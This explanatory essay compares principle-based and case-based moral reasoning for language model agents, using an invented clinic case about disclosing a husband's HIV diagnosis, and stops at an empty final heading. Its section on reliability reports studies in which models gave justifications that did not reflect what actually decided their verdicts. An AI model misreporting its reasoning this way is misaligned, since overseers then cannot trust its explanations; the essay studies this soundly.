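# Framework-driven and case-based normative reasoning in language model agents

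## Two ways to reach a verdict

Normative reasoning is reasoning about what someone must, may or must not do. People do it using moral principles, laws and workplace rules, and software built on large language models now has to do it too. Two methods long predate this software. Framework-driven reasoning derives a verdict from a theory, a set of principles or a written rule. Case-based reasoning reaches a verdict by identifying which previously decided situations the new one resembles. Researchers have begun to build both methods into language models and to test which makes a model's decisions more reliable.

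A large language model is an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to perform tasks such as answering questions or summarising documents. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an AI agent as one that performs complex tasks, uses tools and interacts with its environment "with little to no human oversight". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that agents differ from earlier generative AI in that "they can act". If a chatbot gives bad advice about a friend's secret, a person can still decide whether to take it, but an agent with access to the mailbox may send a message about the secret before anyone looks.

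In a norm-laden situation, what an agent should do depends on moral, legal or organisational norms as well as facts and goals. For example, an agent can find the cheapest flight to Oslo from facts and goals alone, but it must also consider norms when deciding whether to book the flight on a client's card before the client has agreed to the fare.

Agents will face such situations without a rule that covers them. One reason is that a company with forty rules has 780 pairs of rules that might conflict, and nobody writes a tie-breaker for every pair. Another is that lawmakers cannot settle the future in advance. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), which compares AI models with judges, draws on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to explain that lawmakers do not know which facts will arise and have not worked out what they would want if those facts did. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell,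 Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, also acknowledges that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation".

### Frameworks and precedents

A framework is an explicit theory, set of principles or written rule set that a reasoner is meant to use to derive a verdict. Framework-driven reasoning starts from the framework and the facts of the situation. It produces a verdict with a derivation showing that a norm applies, that its conditions hold in this situation, and that the action is therefore required, allowed or forbidden.

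*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) has the tidiest version of framework-driven reasoning. It encodes each norm as a frame with three slots. The context is what has to be true for the norm to be active, the behaviour is what the norm is about, and the evaluation is "obligatory", "optional" or "impermissible". If a patient tells her clinic "You may share my prescriptions with my husband", the behaviour is sharing the prescriptions with him and the evaluation is "optional". Applying a finished frame is close to mechanical, but few of the frameworks people argue from can be applied that way. Under utilitarianism, the right action is the one with the best consequences overall, but the reasoner has to estimate those consequences. Principlism, a very influential approach in medical ethics, has a few mid-level principles that can conflict.

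Case-based reasoning compares the facts of a new situation with precedents, which are past cases recorded with their facts and a decision, or label. It returns the label of the precedents that match best, together with the comparison that supports the match, though sometimes it returns nothing. In casuistry, the form of the method that bioethicists revived from early modern theology, the reasoner asks whether the new case is more like one clear case or another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics*, the reasoner then asks whether the fit is close enough to justify confidence.

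Neither method is sufficient on its own. Caputo uses Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in the park: the word "vehicles" gets its meaning from examples, and no amount of further drafting will cover every possible vehicle. Past cases, in turn, are no help until something picks out which facts mattered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point against the purest casuists, since analogy needs principles, or at least a sense of what is relevant, to guide it. The methods therefore differ in which input determines the verdict. Reasoning is framework-driven if rewriting the principles would change the verdict, and case-based if reversing the labels on the past cases would change it. In much real reasoning, especially in courts, either change would alter the verdict.

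The distinction between strict rules and good judgment is separate from the one between frameworks and cases. Askell and colleagues say that clear rules are predictable and transparent and make a model harder to manipulate, while judgment can adapt to novel situations. They generally prefer judgment. In *Claude’s new constitution*, which introduced the document, Anthropic explains that models need "to apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules". Broad principles are still a framework in the sense used here, so a model that applies them flexibly is not necessarily reasoning from cases.

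### The clinic's message desk

An invented example makes the methods easier to compare. An agent at a clinic reads patients' messages and either replies or forwards them to staff. It can also consult patients' records. A man whom the clinic has just diagnosed with HIV writes to ask the clinic to tell no one. His wife, who is also a patient there, writes to ask whether anything in her own care should change. Her message does not mention HIV or show whether she knows about his diagnosis.

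The agent can disclose the diagnosis to her, stay silent about it, or pass the matter to a clinician. Each option is more complicated than it sounds. If the agent stays silent about the diagnosis, it still has to reply to her, and telling her that nothing needs to change might be false. Passing the matter on could involve a staff member who did not know of the diagnosis, and the man did not say whether "no one" included the clinic's doctors. She could also infer that something is wrong even from a neutral "a doctor will call you".

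A framework-driven agent would receive these facts and, say, the clinic's confidentiality policy. One could also write the man's request as a norm frame, with telling anyone the diagnosis as the behaviour and "impermissible" as the evaluation. The context slot is hard to fill, because he did not say whether he meant the request to hold when another patient's health might depend on the answer. A case-based agent would receive the same facts and a file of the clinic's earlier decisions. Suppose that in one case staff kept a woman's pregnancy from her husband at her request, and in another they warned a tuberculosis patient's household against his wishes. The two cases have opposite labels, and the agent has to work out which one this case resembles.

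### How a method gets into a model

A developer can supply a framework or a set of cases at several stages of a model's development and use. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text, so that it can continue "Once upon a" with "time". Each later stage either adjusts the model or gives it input.

The prompt is the text that a model receives and responds to. It can contain the clinic's policy, ten earlier decisions, or both, and whoever runs the agent can edit it quickly. A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. Writing out intermediate steps can improve accuracy on complex tasks and gives people something to inspect, but this text is also model output and may not record what produced the answer.

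Retrieval means finding stored items similar to the present case and placing them in the prompt. Usually, a program converts each stored text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. It converts the new text the same way and fetches the items whose vectors are closest. It often measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is the dot product u·v of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and equals 1 when they point the same way. Similarity of text is only a rough measure of the similarity that matters in ethics or law. For example, the wife's message at the clinic reads like a routine question about check-ups, but the useful precedent may concern another disease and share almost no words with her message.

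Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as several thousand dilemmas with their decisions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and a reward signal makes the desirable ones more likely. When the rewards come from people's ratings, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Their effects therefore persist when the prompt contains no policy or precedents, and are much harder to inspect or undo than those of a prompt.

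### Four yardsticks of reliability

The easiest measure to compute is agreement with a reference verdict, which is the share of test cases in which the agent's verdict matches a recorded one. The recorded verdicts may come from a community's decisions, the consensus of an expert panel, or a written policy. A popular source is r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and commenters say who was at fault.

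High agreement shows that a model can reproduce the record, but the record may be wrong. A forum attracts a particular crowd, experts can share a blind spot, and a policy can be badly drafted. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that most studies compare models with a "ground truth" although reasonable moral disagreement rules out a definitive one. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) goes further, arguing by analogy that a system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would not be competent at mathematics. It would repeat people's mistakes. The objection has less force where the reference is a policy and the aim is compliance. A clinic may want its agent to comply with policy, but the score then measures compliance and is little evidence of ethical competence.

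Consistency means giving the same verdict to cases that do not differ in any relevant way, and it can be tested without a reference verdict. Testers change a detail that should not matter and count how often the verdict flips. The hard part is deciding which details should not matter. The UAB Reporter (2026), describing work by the philosopher Joshua May with researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, gives the example of lying to one's spouse, where a surprise party is morally relevant but the day of the week is not.

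van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, ran such a test on 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum. They had one model rewrite each story while keeping the conflict the same, and asked four others, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among them, for verdicts. Small edits, such as an extra irrelevant sentence, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. That is hardly more than noise, because the models disagreed with themselves in 4 to 13% of cases when they judged an identical text again. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and found the core conflict intact in every one, though a change of narrator may still alter what a reader infers about the people involved, so some of those flips are perhaps defensible.

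The format of the question affected the verdict more than the wording of the story did. On a smaller sample, two structured formats produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. With a third format added, in which the model saw only the story and gave free-form advice, all three matched in 35.7% of cases. The lower figure should be treated with some caution because two people who sorted a sample of the free-form answers into the five possible verdicts agreed on only about two thirds of them. All four models are also well behind current ones. The finding that seems most likely to last is that rewriting a story flipped the verdict more often in contested cases, where an agent most needs a method. To measure how contested each story was, the researchers sampled fifteen verdicts on each of 200 unaltered stories and computed the normalized entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log 5, where pₖ is the share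 of samples giving verdict k. It is 0 when all fifteen agree and 1 when the five verdicts are equally common. Stories with higher entropy flipped more often, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.71 depending on the model.

An agent can easily be consistent by following a bad rule, such as forwarding every message to a clinician or disclosing every diagnosis to the patient's spouse.

Transfer is the ability to reach sound verdicts in situations unlike those in the framework's examples, the precedents or the training data. A fair test holds back a whole category of cases, such as all those about genetic test results, because a tenth of the data held back at random will contain near-copies of the rest. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the field, describes a 2024 finding that models were consistent within a test, but the abstract values they expressed did not carry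 over to their concrete judgments.

The remaining criterion is resistance to rationalization, where rationalization means giving reasons for a verdict that were not what determined it. May and his co-authors distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. A model that rationalizes well can have moral performance without moral competence. *Reasoning or Rhetoric* (2026), a study of 13 models, found that some models stated justifications that did not match the actions they chose.

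In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) compared the reasoning that models wrote before a verdict with the justification they gave afterwards, on 200 ambiguous dilemmas. They sorted each text by its main type of argument, such as an argument from consequences or from an established rule. The type differed between the two texts in at least 20% of dilemmas for each of the eight models they could compare. This is limited evidence of rationalization, because a reasoner can hold two good arguments and present the clearer one, a single AI judge sorted the texts, and for two of the models the "reasoning" was only a summary generated by the provider.

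A single agent can do well on some yardsticks and poorly on others. The agent at the clinic, for example, might learn to forward any message when "HIV" appears in the record of the sender or the sender's spouse, and then write a thoughtful paragraph about weighing privacy against harm. If the clinic's policy is to forward such messages, the agent would agree with it perfectly. It would also be perfectly consistent, because rewording the wife's question wouldn't change the verdict. But the paragraph would play no part in that verdict, and if the next husband's diagnosis were syphilis, the agent would tell his wife that nothing in her care needs to change.

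## Reasoning from principles

### Deduction from a single theory

The most direct way to get a verdict from a framework is deduction, which derives what to do from one general norm and the facts. At the clinic's message desk, a utilitarian agent would compare the expected consequences of its three options and choose the best. It would have no second norm to weigh against the result, which is much of the method's appeal. Henry Sidgwick defended utilitarianism in the nineteenth century partly because it could settle conflicts between everyday duties, such as keeping a promise and rescuing a stranger. Philosophers who entered bioethics in the early 1970s had similar hopes for their own theories.

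Most bioethicists soon gave up this approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one reason was that no theory prevailed over its rivals. An ethicist who used Kant's categorical imperative to settle a hospital case could not explain why the patients should be bound by the theory she had chosen. Another reason was that theories were too general to settle particular decisions. Norman Daniels, who based an account of fair access to health care on John Rawls's theory of justice, later conceded that philosophical theory is not fine-grained enough for actual policy. Alasdair MacIntyre also noticed that people who disagree about the rules of morality often agree easily about a concrete case, which is hard to explain if their verdicts come from the rules.

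This makes any single moral theory a poor basis for a clinic whose patients and staff hold different ones, though it doesn't refute utilitarianism or Kant's ethics.

### Principles that can lose

The alternative that most bioethicists adopted uses several principles and treats none as absolute. Furlan's *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* traces it to the British philosopher W.D. Ross, who in the 1930s defended a short list of basic duties, including keeping promises, repairing wrongs one has done, justice, beneficence and non-maleficence. Ross called them prima facie duties. If only one applies to an action, it decides the matter. If two conflict, the more important one takes precedence, but the other still counts, so someone who rightly breaks a promise still has a reason to apologise.

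Tom Beauchamp and James Childress brought this structure into medicine in their 1979 textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Their approach, known as principlism, has four principles, which Beauchamp defines in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*. Respect for autonomy means respecting people's capacity to make their own decisions. Non-maleficence means not causing harm. Beneficence means providing benefits and balancing them against risks and costs, and justice means distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly. They take these principles from a common morality that they think all reasonable people share. Beauchamp is a rule utilitarian and Childress a Christian deontologist, so their collaboration is some evidence that people can agree on the principles without agreeing on an ethical theory.

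At the clinic, respect for autonomy supports the husband's request for secrecy. It also supports informing his wife, who cannot make informed decisions about her own body while the clinic withholds what it knows. Non-maleficence counts against falsely telling her that nothing needs to change, and beneficence favours getting her tested. Justice adds less, though the clinic owes both spouses the same standard of care.

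One could settle such conflicts by ranking the principles in advance, as Tristram Engelhardt did when he put autonomy above beneficence. But a ranking does not help when both sides can appeal to autonomy, and if only the husband's autonomy counted, the clinic would have to keep his secret however great the danger to his wife. Beauchamp and Childress doubt that any ranking of their principles would hold up, and rely on specification and balancing instead.

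### Specification

The philosopher Henry Richardson proposed specification in 1990 because he found the intuitive balancing of principles arbitrary. In specification, the reasoner makes the norms more precise until they no longer conflict, instead of asking which one weighs more.

On Richardson's definition, as Furlan sets it out, a narrower norm p specifies a general norm q if every act that satisfies p also satisfies q, p adds substantive clauses to q, and those clauses are relevant to q. This assumes for now that both norms are absolute. The clauses can concern what, where, when, why, how, by what means, by whom or to whom. Merely adding an exception does not count.

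The first condition rules out some norms that seem to meet it. Beauchamp and Childress once offered "Follow a patient's advance directive whenever it is clear and relevant" as a specification of respect for autonomy. (An advance directive records what treatment someone wants if she later cannot decide.) Richardson objected, as DeMarco and Ford (2006) explain in *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation*, that a patient might change her mind and then lose the capacity to decide before she updates the document. A doctor who followed the outdated directive would satisfy the narrower norm without respecting her autonomy.

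The clinic's agent could start with two general norms: respect patients' control over their health information, and protect patients from serious harm. It could narrow the first by specifying who may learn a diagnosis: "Respect a patient's control over his diagnosis by revealing it to no one outside the staff treating him unless he agrees." It could narrow the second by specifying how to protect patients and who should do it: "Protect a patient from infection by having a clinician offer her the tests her situation calls for." The agent can then satisfy both norms by forwarding the wife's message to a clinician who already treats her husband and telling her that a clinician will answer her question.

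The second norm fails Richardson's first condition. The wife may decline a test that nobody gives her a reason to take, and then the clinic has followed the narrower norm without protecting her. A rival version of the first norm is "Respect a patient's control over his diagnosis by revealing it only to people whose own health depends on knowing it," which would allow the clinic to tell her. Its defenders would argue that control over one's own information never included keeping a spouse in danger, while opponents would say the new clause is an unacknowledged exception. The principle of autonomy does not settle this dispute, which illustrates Furlan's complaint that a specified norm must somehow both preserve the original norm's content and change it.

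Beauchamp's answer is reflective equilibrium, in which people revise principles and case verdicts against each other until they fit. A specification is acceptable if it increases the mutual support among the norms and judgments that have survived this process. This test helps eliminate eccentric specifications. But the clinic's earlier decision to keep a woman's pregnancy from her husband fits the first version, and its decision to warn a tuberculosis patient's household fits the second. Someone still has to explain why the cases differ or reject one of the decisions.

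### Balancing

Beauchamp and Childress kept balancing for conflicts that specification does not remove. Critics complained that it was too intuitive, so they added conditions, which Tomlinson, in *Balancing Principles in Beauchamp and Childress*, quotes from the fourth edition of their book. A reasoner may infringe one norm for the sake of another only if:

- she can offer better reasons for acting on the overriding norm than on the infringed one
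- the goal that justifies the infringement has a realistic prospect of success
- no morally preferable alternative is available
- the infringement is the least that will achieve the goal
- she tries to minimise its negative effects.

Suppose the agent considers telling the wife about the diagnosis at once. The goal is realistic, since she could get tested and take precautions. But there are better alternatives. A clinician could first ask the husband to tell her himself, or offer her a test without explaining why. Immediate disclosure therefore fails the conditions, and the agent should pass the matter on. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require deciding whether privacy or safety matters more.

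Suppose the clinician tries both alternatives, but the husband refuses and his wife declines the test because she sees no need for it. The clinician could still keep the infringement small by telling her only that she may have been exposed to HIV. The remaining condition is that the reasons for protecting her must be better than the reasons for keeping his secret, but whether they are was the original question.

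Tomlinson argues that this happens whenever a conflict is real. The last four conditions help to find the action that infringes norms least, but once they have shown that some infringement is unavoidable, they do not help to decide which norm should give way. Beauchamp and Childress discuss a physician whose patient has tested positive for HIV but does not want to know the result, although his ignorance may endanger his sexual partners. They conclude that the physician was right to tell him, and Tomlinson points out that they defend this conclusion in a single sentence about the possible consequences.

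DeMarco and Ford reply that balancing need not be intuitive. In what they call deliberative balancing, the reasoner explains why one value matters more in the case at hand. In the clinic case, the relevant considerations would include how likely the wife is to catch the virus, how much early treatment would help her, and how much disclosure would harm her husband. The agent may not know some of these facts, since the records probably do not show whether the couple still sleep together. Such reasons make the verdict less arbitrary, and a critic can identify the one she would weigh differently, but the reasoner must still make the final comparison. Shea (2020) argues in *Principlism's Balancing Act* that both specification and balancing depend on some account of human goods and evils, and that principlism does not have one.

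### Is principlism only a checklist?

K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert had made a broader version of this complaint in 1990. They called the principles little more than headings for values, with no theory to connect them or to decide between them when they conflict. In *Common Morality as an Alternative to Principlism*, Clouser (1995) adds that the principles "have no content in and of themselves". The clinic example gives the charge some support, since the husband's claim and his wife's both came under the heading of "autonomy".

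Beauchamp accepts that principles help to organise and classify, but denies that this is all they do. If a stranger asks the clinic for the wife's records, respect for autonomy is enough to justify a refusal. He says that he and Childress always insisted on more specific rules for harder cases, and that the rules Clouser and Gert prefer seem to give more guidance only because they are more specific. Even as a checklist, principles have some value, because an agent with only a confidentiality policy might never have considered the wife's autonomy.

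It is also unclear whether a unified theory would do better. Gert and his co-authors base their moral rules on avoiding harm. DeMarco and Ford report Richardson's objection that harms differ in kind and do not fit on a single scale, so Gert and his co-authors also have to balance intuitively. A broken confidence and an untreated infection are both harms, but we cannot tell from that alone which is worse. Clouser and Gert are right that the four principles leave conflicts open, but their own theory appears to leave the same conflicts open, as conflicts between harms.

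### Can anyone write morality down?

A more radical objection, the uncodifiability thesis, is that no finite set of rules can fully describe how moral verdicts depend on ordinary facts. The philosopher John McDowell argued that however thoughtful a moral code was, applying it mechanically would sometimes seem wrong even to its author.

Ross let the weight of a duty vary from case to case, but thought that breaking a promise always counts against an action. Jonathan Dancy's particularism goes further and lets the direction vary too, so a feature that counts against one action may count in favour of another. The husband's wish for secrecy normally counts against telling his wife. If he wants secrecy so that he can keep exposing her to the virus, a particularist could say that the wish counts for nothing, or even in favour of telling her. A follower of Ross would say that it still counts a little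 against telling her, but that her safety outweighs it.

Both would tell her, which supports the view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the two positions differ little in practice. They could still differ over how to tell her. If the husband's claim still has some force, the clinic has a reason to reveal as little as possible and to let him know beforehand. Beauchamp and Childress's conditions about keeping an infringement small make the most sense if that is true.

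Furlan defends uncodifiability partly by arguing that facts can combine in infinitely many ways, so finite principles cannot capture them all. This does not follow, because the rule that a number is even if it is divisible by two is finite but applies to infinitely many numbers. Furlan would also need to claim that moral relevance shifts in ways no manageable rule can track. His practical argument is more convincing. Norms that listed every possible exception would run to many pages, and each new conflict between them would require another norm. He compares the result to the 70,000-page US tax code.

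Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that people could not learn moral terms from a limited number of examples and apply them to new cases unless there were a pattern to learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out a related argument that a good moral judge must have at least implicit knowledge of regularities, and that principles state those regularities. Furlan answers that the pattern may be one that nobody can state as a rule. This is reasonable, and language models make it easier to believe, since they learn from examples and pick up patterns that nobody can write out as a list of principles.

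An agent that relied on particularism alone would be hard to hold to account. If staff asked why it had told the wife, it could say only that the facts, taken together, favoured telling her, and treating a similar couple differently last week would not count against it. According to a note in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (2024), Dancy himself has allowed that a few generalisations may hold without exception, such as that purposely inflicting undeserved pain is wrong. Onora O'Neill and Roger Crisp take a more moderate view, on which principles are always partly indeterminate and people need judgment to apply them. On this view, no code can be complete, but principles still serve as reasons that others can examine.

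### Which method hides more?

Carson Strong, a defender of casuistry, attacked specification by trying it on a detailed case. Richardson had specified norms for cases where parents want to withhold nutrition and hydration from a severely malformed newborn. One norm depends on whether the child would be "better off dead", and another tells doctors to respect parents' reasonable choices as long as these respect the child's rights. Strong described a girl with trisomy 18, a chromosomal disorder, who had serious heart defects, an oesophagus that did not reach her stomach, and a 10% chance of surviving her first year. People would dispute whether she would be better off dead and whether she had a right to surgery, which are the questions Richardson's norms depend on. Strong compared her with two infants whose cases seemed clearer and concluded that her parents could refuse treatment.

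Rauprich (2011) replied in *Specification and other methods for determining morally relevant facts* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*) that Strong's approach has much the same structure and function as specification, and that applied ethics needs some such method. DeMarco and Ford's reading of the case supports the comparison. Strong's reasons were the girl's chance of survival and the severity of her cognitive impairment, and he could have given them without mentioning the other infants. This is a good answer to the claim that casuistry is superior, but it doesn't make "better off dead" any easier to apply.

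DeMarco and Ford think both methods hide too much. A specified norm states a conclusion without the argument for it. Their example is Beauchamp's rule that doctors should respect parents' religious refusal of a blood transfusion for their child unless the refusal amounts to abuse or neglect or violates the child's rights. The rule does not state how likely death must be, or how burdensome the treatment, for the verdict to change. Balancing makes those quantities explicit. Richardson objects, conversely, that balancing "tends to mask the real reasons at work" and gives people an excuse for laziness.

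Each side's criticism of the other's method holds when people use that method carelessly. "Safety outweighs privacy here" explains no more than a bare rule does. When people use both methods well, balancing probably shows more of the reasoning within a single case, while specification makes it easier to check consistency across cases. With a written norm, the clinic's staff can see whether the agent treats a syphilis diagnosis as it treated HIV. An agent that balances afresh each time could reach opposite verdicts and explain both plausibly. As a compromise, DeMarco and Ford sensibly suggest turning the result of balancing into a rule of thumb that states the considerations behind it.

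### Do people's principles predict their decisions?

These arguments concern how people ought to reason. Page (2012), in *The four principles*, tested whether the importance that people attach to the principles predicts what they decide. Ninety-four first-year psychology students in Australia read four medical scenarios, rated how ethical the action in each one was, and said whether they would do the same. They then compared all 15 pairs of six principles, which were the usual four plus confidentiality and truth-telling. Page used these comparisons to calculate how much weight each student gave to each principle.

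Non-maleficence had the highest average weight, at 0.25 against 0.12 to 0.16 for the others. But none of the 24 correlations between the weights and the ethical ratings was statistically significant, and they ranged only from −0.17 to 0.12. Even in a scenario that set a doctor's right to confidentiality against possible harm to future patients, the weight students gave to confidentiality had a correlation of just 0.07 with their judgment. The results were similar for what students said they would do.

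The study could have missed a weak relationship, because with 94 people a correlation must reach about 0.2 to be significant. The students were not clinicians, and their comparisons were inconsistent, averaging 0.32 on a scale where 0 is perfect consistency, 1 is random and the recommended limit is 0.10.

The finding counts against using a general ranking of values to forecast decisions, and it resembles the earlier finding that language models' abstract values did not carry over to their concrete judgments. Even a firmer result would not show that principlism is mistaken, because Ross, Beauchamp and Childress all expect the weight of a principle to depend on the case, and Page suggests that the details of a scenario may have changed the weights. Page also describes a study by Landau and Osmo in which Israeli social workers most often ranked protection of life first (45% did), but changed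 the order of their principles from one case to the next.

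## Reasoning from past cases

The Israeli social workers who reordered their principles from one case to the next were doing roughly what casuists recommend. Casuists start from cases whose verdicts are clear and extend those verdicts to harder cases by analogy. They think the details of a case determine how much weight a principle has there. Albert Jonsen, a bioethicist, and Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher, revived the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), when most people knew "casuistry" only as an insult.

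### From clear cases to hard ones

Jonsen and Toulmin locate moral knowledge in paradigm cases, examples of fairness, cruelty or lying so plain that even a small child "knows at a glance" what to think of them. The bioethicist John Arras, in *Principles and Particularity* (1994), gives the example of the Nazi doctors' hypothermia experiments on prisoners. We are surer that these experiments were wrong than of any theory about why, and we would reject a theory that approved of them.

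A casuist begins a new case by describing in detail who is acting, what they propose to do, and where, when and how. She then lists the maxims people usually invoke in such situations, for example "parents should normally make medical decisions for their children". Next she places the case between two paradigm cases, one in which the conduct was clearly acceptable and one in which it clearly was not, and asks which it resembles more in the respects that matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her confidence should fall as the differences between the new case and the paradigm mount. At some point the paradigm no longer supports any verdict, and she has to look for another paradigm.

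Suppose the medical director of a nursing home wants to film patients with Alzheimer's disease at meals to learn why some of them refuse to eat. The patients cannot give informed consent, and the Nazi experiments are a paradigm of research without consent. But Arras points out that the circumstances differ in almost every respect. The study involves watching people eat, the patients' families have agreed to it, and an ethics committee oversees it. He thinks it may be so far from the paradigm that it is justified without the patients' consent.

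Arras (2017), in *Methods in Bioethics*, works through a harder case from an intensive care unit for infants. Robert Johnson was born at 28 weeks. At ten months he weighed three kilograms, depended on a ventilator, and had suffered strokes and seizures. The staff felt that they were torturing him for no good reason, but his parents wanted everything done. One paradigm was the ordinary case in which well-informed parents decide. The other was a baby with trisomy 18 whom the unit had treated some years earlier. The parents had called surgery God's will, but the staff refused to operate because it would have been painful and futile. The team decided that Robert's case was closer to that baby's, since treatment was futile and very burdensome in both.

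The comparison gave the vague phrase "excessive burden" a concrete meaning. But the staff had made the earlier decision themselves, and Robert's parents had no file of cases to cite against it. Arras warns that descriptions of medical cases often leave out how nurses, social workers and others saw them.

### The clinic's file of decisions

Richard Miller, a scholar of religion, distinguishes two occasions for casuistry, when people doubt whether a rule applies and when two rules clearly apply but conflict. Both arise at the clinic's message desk. The husband's request to "tell no one" may or may not cover the clinic's own doctors, and the duty to keep his secret conflicts with the duty to protect his wife.

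The clinic's two earlier decisions, to keep the pregnancy secret and to disclose the tuberculosis, could serve as paradigms. The maxims are to keep patients' secrets and to protect people from infections they do not know about.

The pregnancy case resembles the HIV case because in both a patient wants to keep an intimate fact from a spouse, but the pregnancy did not endanger the husband's health. The tuberculosis case seems to resemble the HIV case in a more important way, because in both, people could catch an infection they did not know about from someone they lived with. A casuist could check this judgment with an intermediate case, such as a man who does not want his sister to learn that he carries a gene for a hereditary cancer. If the casuist thinks the sister has some claim to a warning, even though her brother does nothing to endanger her, then the wife seems to have a stronger claim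 because her husband could infect her.

The case also differs from the tuberculosis case in ways that affect what the clinic should do. Tuberculosis spreads through shared air, so the household could hardly protect itself without a warning. HIV does not spread that way, and nobody has yet asked the husband to tell his wife or offered her a test. A casuist could therefore be confident that the clinic must do something to protect her, but much less confident that the agent should reveal the diagnosis today. The agent should pass the matter to a clinician, as it should under Beauchamp and Childress's conditions on balancing.

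### A commission that agreed on cases

Jonsen and Toulmin's best-known evidence for casuistry comes from the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, which the US Congress created in 1974 after several scandals over research on human subjects. Jonsen was a commissioner and Toulmin a consultant. They report that the commissioners, who had different religious and philosophical views, could usually agree once they set their principles aside and discussed cases, though they disagreed about the reasons for their conclusions. The commissioners began with plain examples of harm and unfairness, then moved on to harder matters, such as research on prisoners and children.

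Congress had asked the Commission for principles, and the Commission supplied some in its Belmont Report. Jonsen says the commissioners wrote the report last, long after they had settled the issues. Other accounts give principles a larger role. Beauchamp, who helped draft the report, says that the Commission struggled with principles from 1974 onwards. According to the National Academies' *Public Moral Discourse*, the Commission's recommendations rested on the principles in the report. None of the insiders was neutral, since Jonsen and Toulmin were promoting casuistry and Beauchamp was promoting principlism.

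Even if Jonsen and Toulmin are right about what happened, their account shows only that people can agree on verdicts without agreeing on reasons. It is not evidence that the verdicts were correct, and nobody ran a second commission that argued from principles to compare with the first.

People who agree for different reasons may also disagree when a new case arrives. Suppose one commissioner opposes drug trials in prisons because prisoners cannot refuse freely, and another because it is unfair to put the risks of research on people who are already badly off. They will agree about most trials, but they may disagree about a trial of a treatment that prisoners urgently need, because such a trial removes the unfairness but not the pressure to take part. Someone who knew only their shared verdicts could not work out how to extend them to this case.

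Agreement on cases is still very useful to a committee that has to make a recommendation. Arras adds that people who lose an argument about a case are likely to feel less aggrieved than people who lose one about their most cherished principles.

### The charge of laxity

Casuistry flourished in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when Catholic priests used it to judge what people told them in confession. The best casuists wrote carefully about lying, usury and revenge. But in his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), Blaise Pascal accused Jesuit casuists of finding excuses for almost anything. He complained that rich penitents who gave generously to the Church could confess a sin, repeat it and confess again for a light penance, while poor penitents received harsh ones.

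Pascal also attacked probabilism, a doctrine that allowed a penitent to follow any opinion a respectable authority had defended, even if the opposite opinion had better support. Once enough casuists had published, a penitent could usually find one who had defended what he wanted to do.

Jonsen and Toulmin reply that Pascal exposed the abuse of casuistry, not a fault in the method. This answers the complaint about rich and poor penitents well, because a confessor who treats them differently for the same sin is not treating like cases alike. It is less convincing about probabilism, because theologians taught that openly as doctrine. Even without probabilism, a large stock of conflicting cases lets people pick the one that suits them. At the clinic, someone who already wants to keep the husband's secret can cite the pregnancy, and someone who wants to reveal it can cite the tuberculosis.

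### What makes two cases alike?

Arras is sympathetic to casuistry, but he argues that casuists cannot move from case to case without some principle of relevance. His example is a proposal to take hearts for transplant from anencephalic infants, who are born without most of their brain and soon die. Supporters compared these infants with brain-dead patients, from whom surgeons already take organs. Opponents compared them with fetuses that cannot survive, and cited the National Commission's judgment that research must not shorten a doomed infant's life. To choose between these comparisons, a casuist needs views about what death is and what makes someone a person, which the cases alone do not supply.

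People can also disagree about what a single precedent established. In 1976 the Supreme Court of New Jersey allowed the withdrawal of a ventilator from Karen Quinlan, who was in a persistent vegetative state. The same court later considered whether a feeding tube could be removed from Claire Conroy, who had severe dementia. Quinlan's case supported removing the tube if the important facts were her bleak prognosis and the small benefit of treatment compared with its burdens, but it was little help if they were her vegetative state and her ventilator.

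Casuists disagree about how to answer this objection. Toulmin thought that principles remind us of features of our past decisions but do not justify anything, so he has no good account of why one feature of the Quinlan case should matter more than another. Jonsen came to accept that principles guide the comparison between cases. On his view, a paradigm is a case in which a principle applies especially clearly, and its verdict extends to a new case to the extent that the principle applies there too. Arras calls this position "theory modest" rather than theory free.

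Jonsen's concession brings casuistry close to principlism, but the two still differ because moderate casuists hold that people learn what a principle means, and how much weight it has, by working through cases. For example, the present right to refuse medical treatment developed through a long series of disputes about particular patients, and nobody could deduce it from a general right to liberty. Moderate casuistry is also still case-based in the sense used earlier, because reversing the labels on the paradigm cases would change its verdicts.

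### Inherited mistakes

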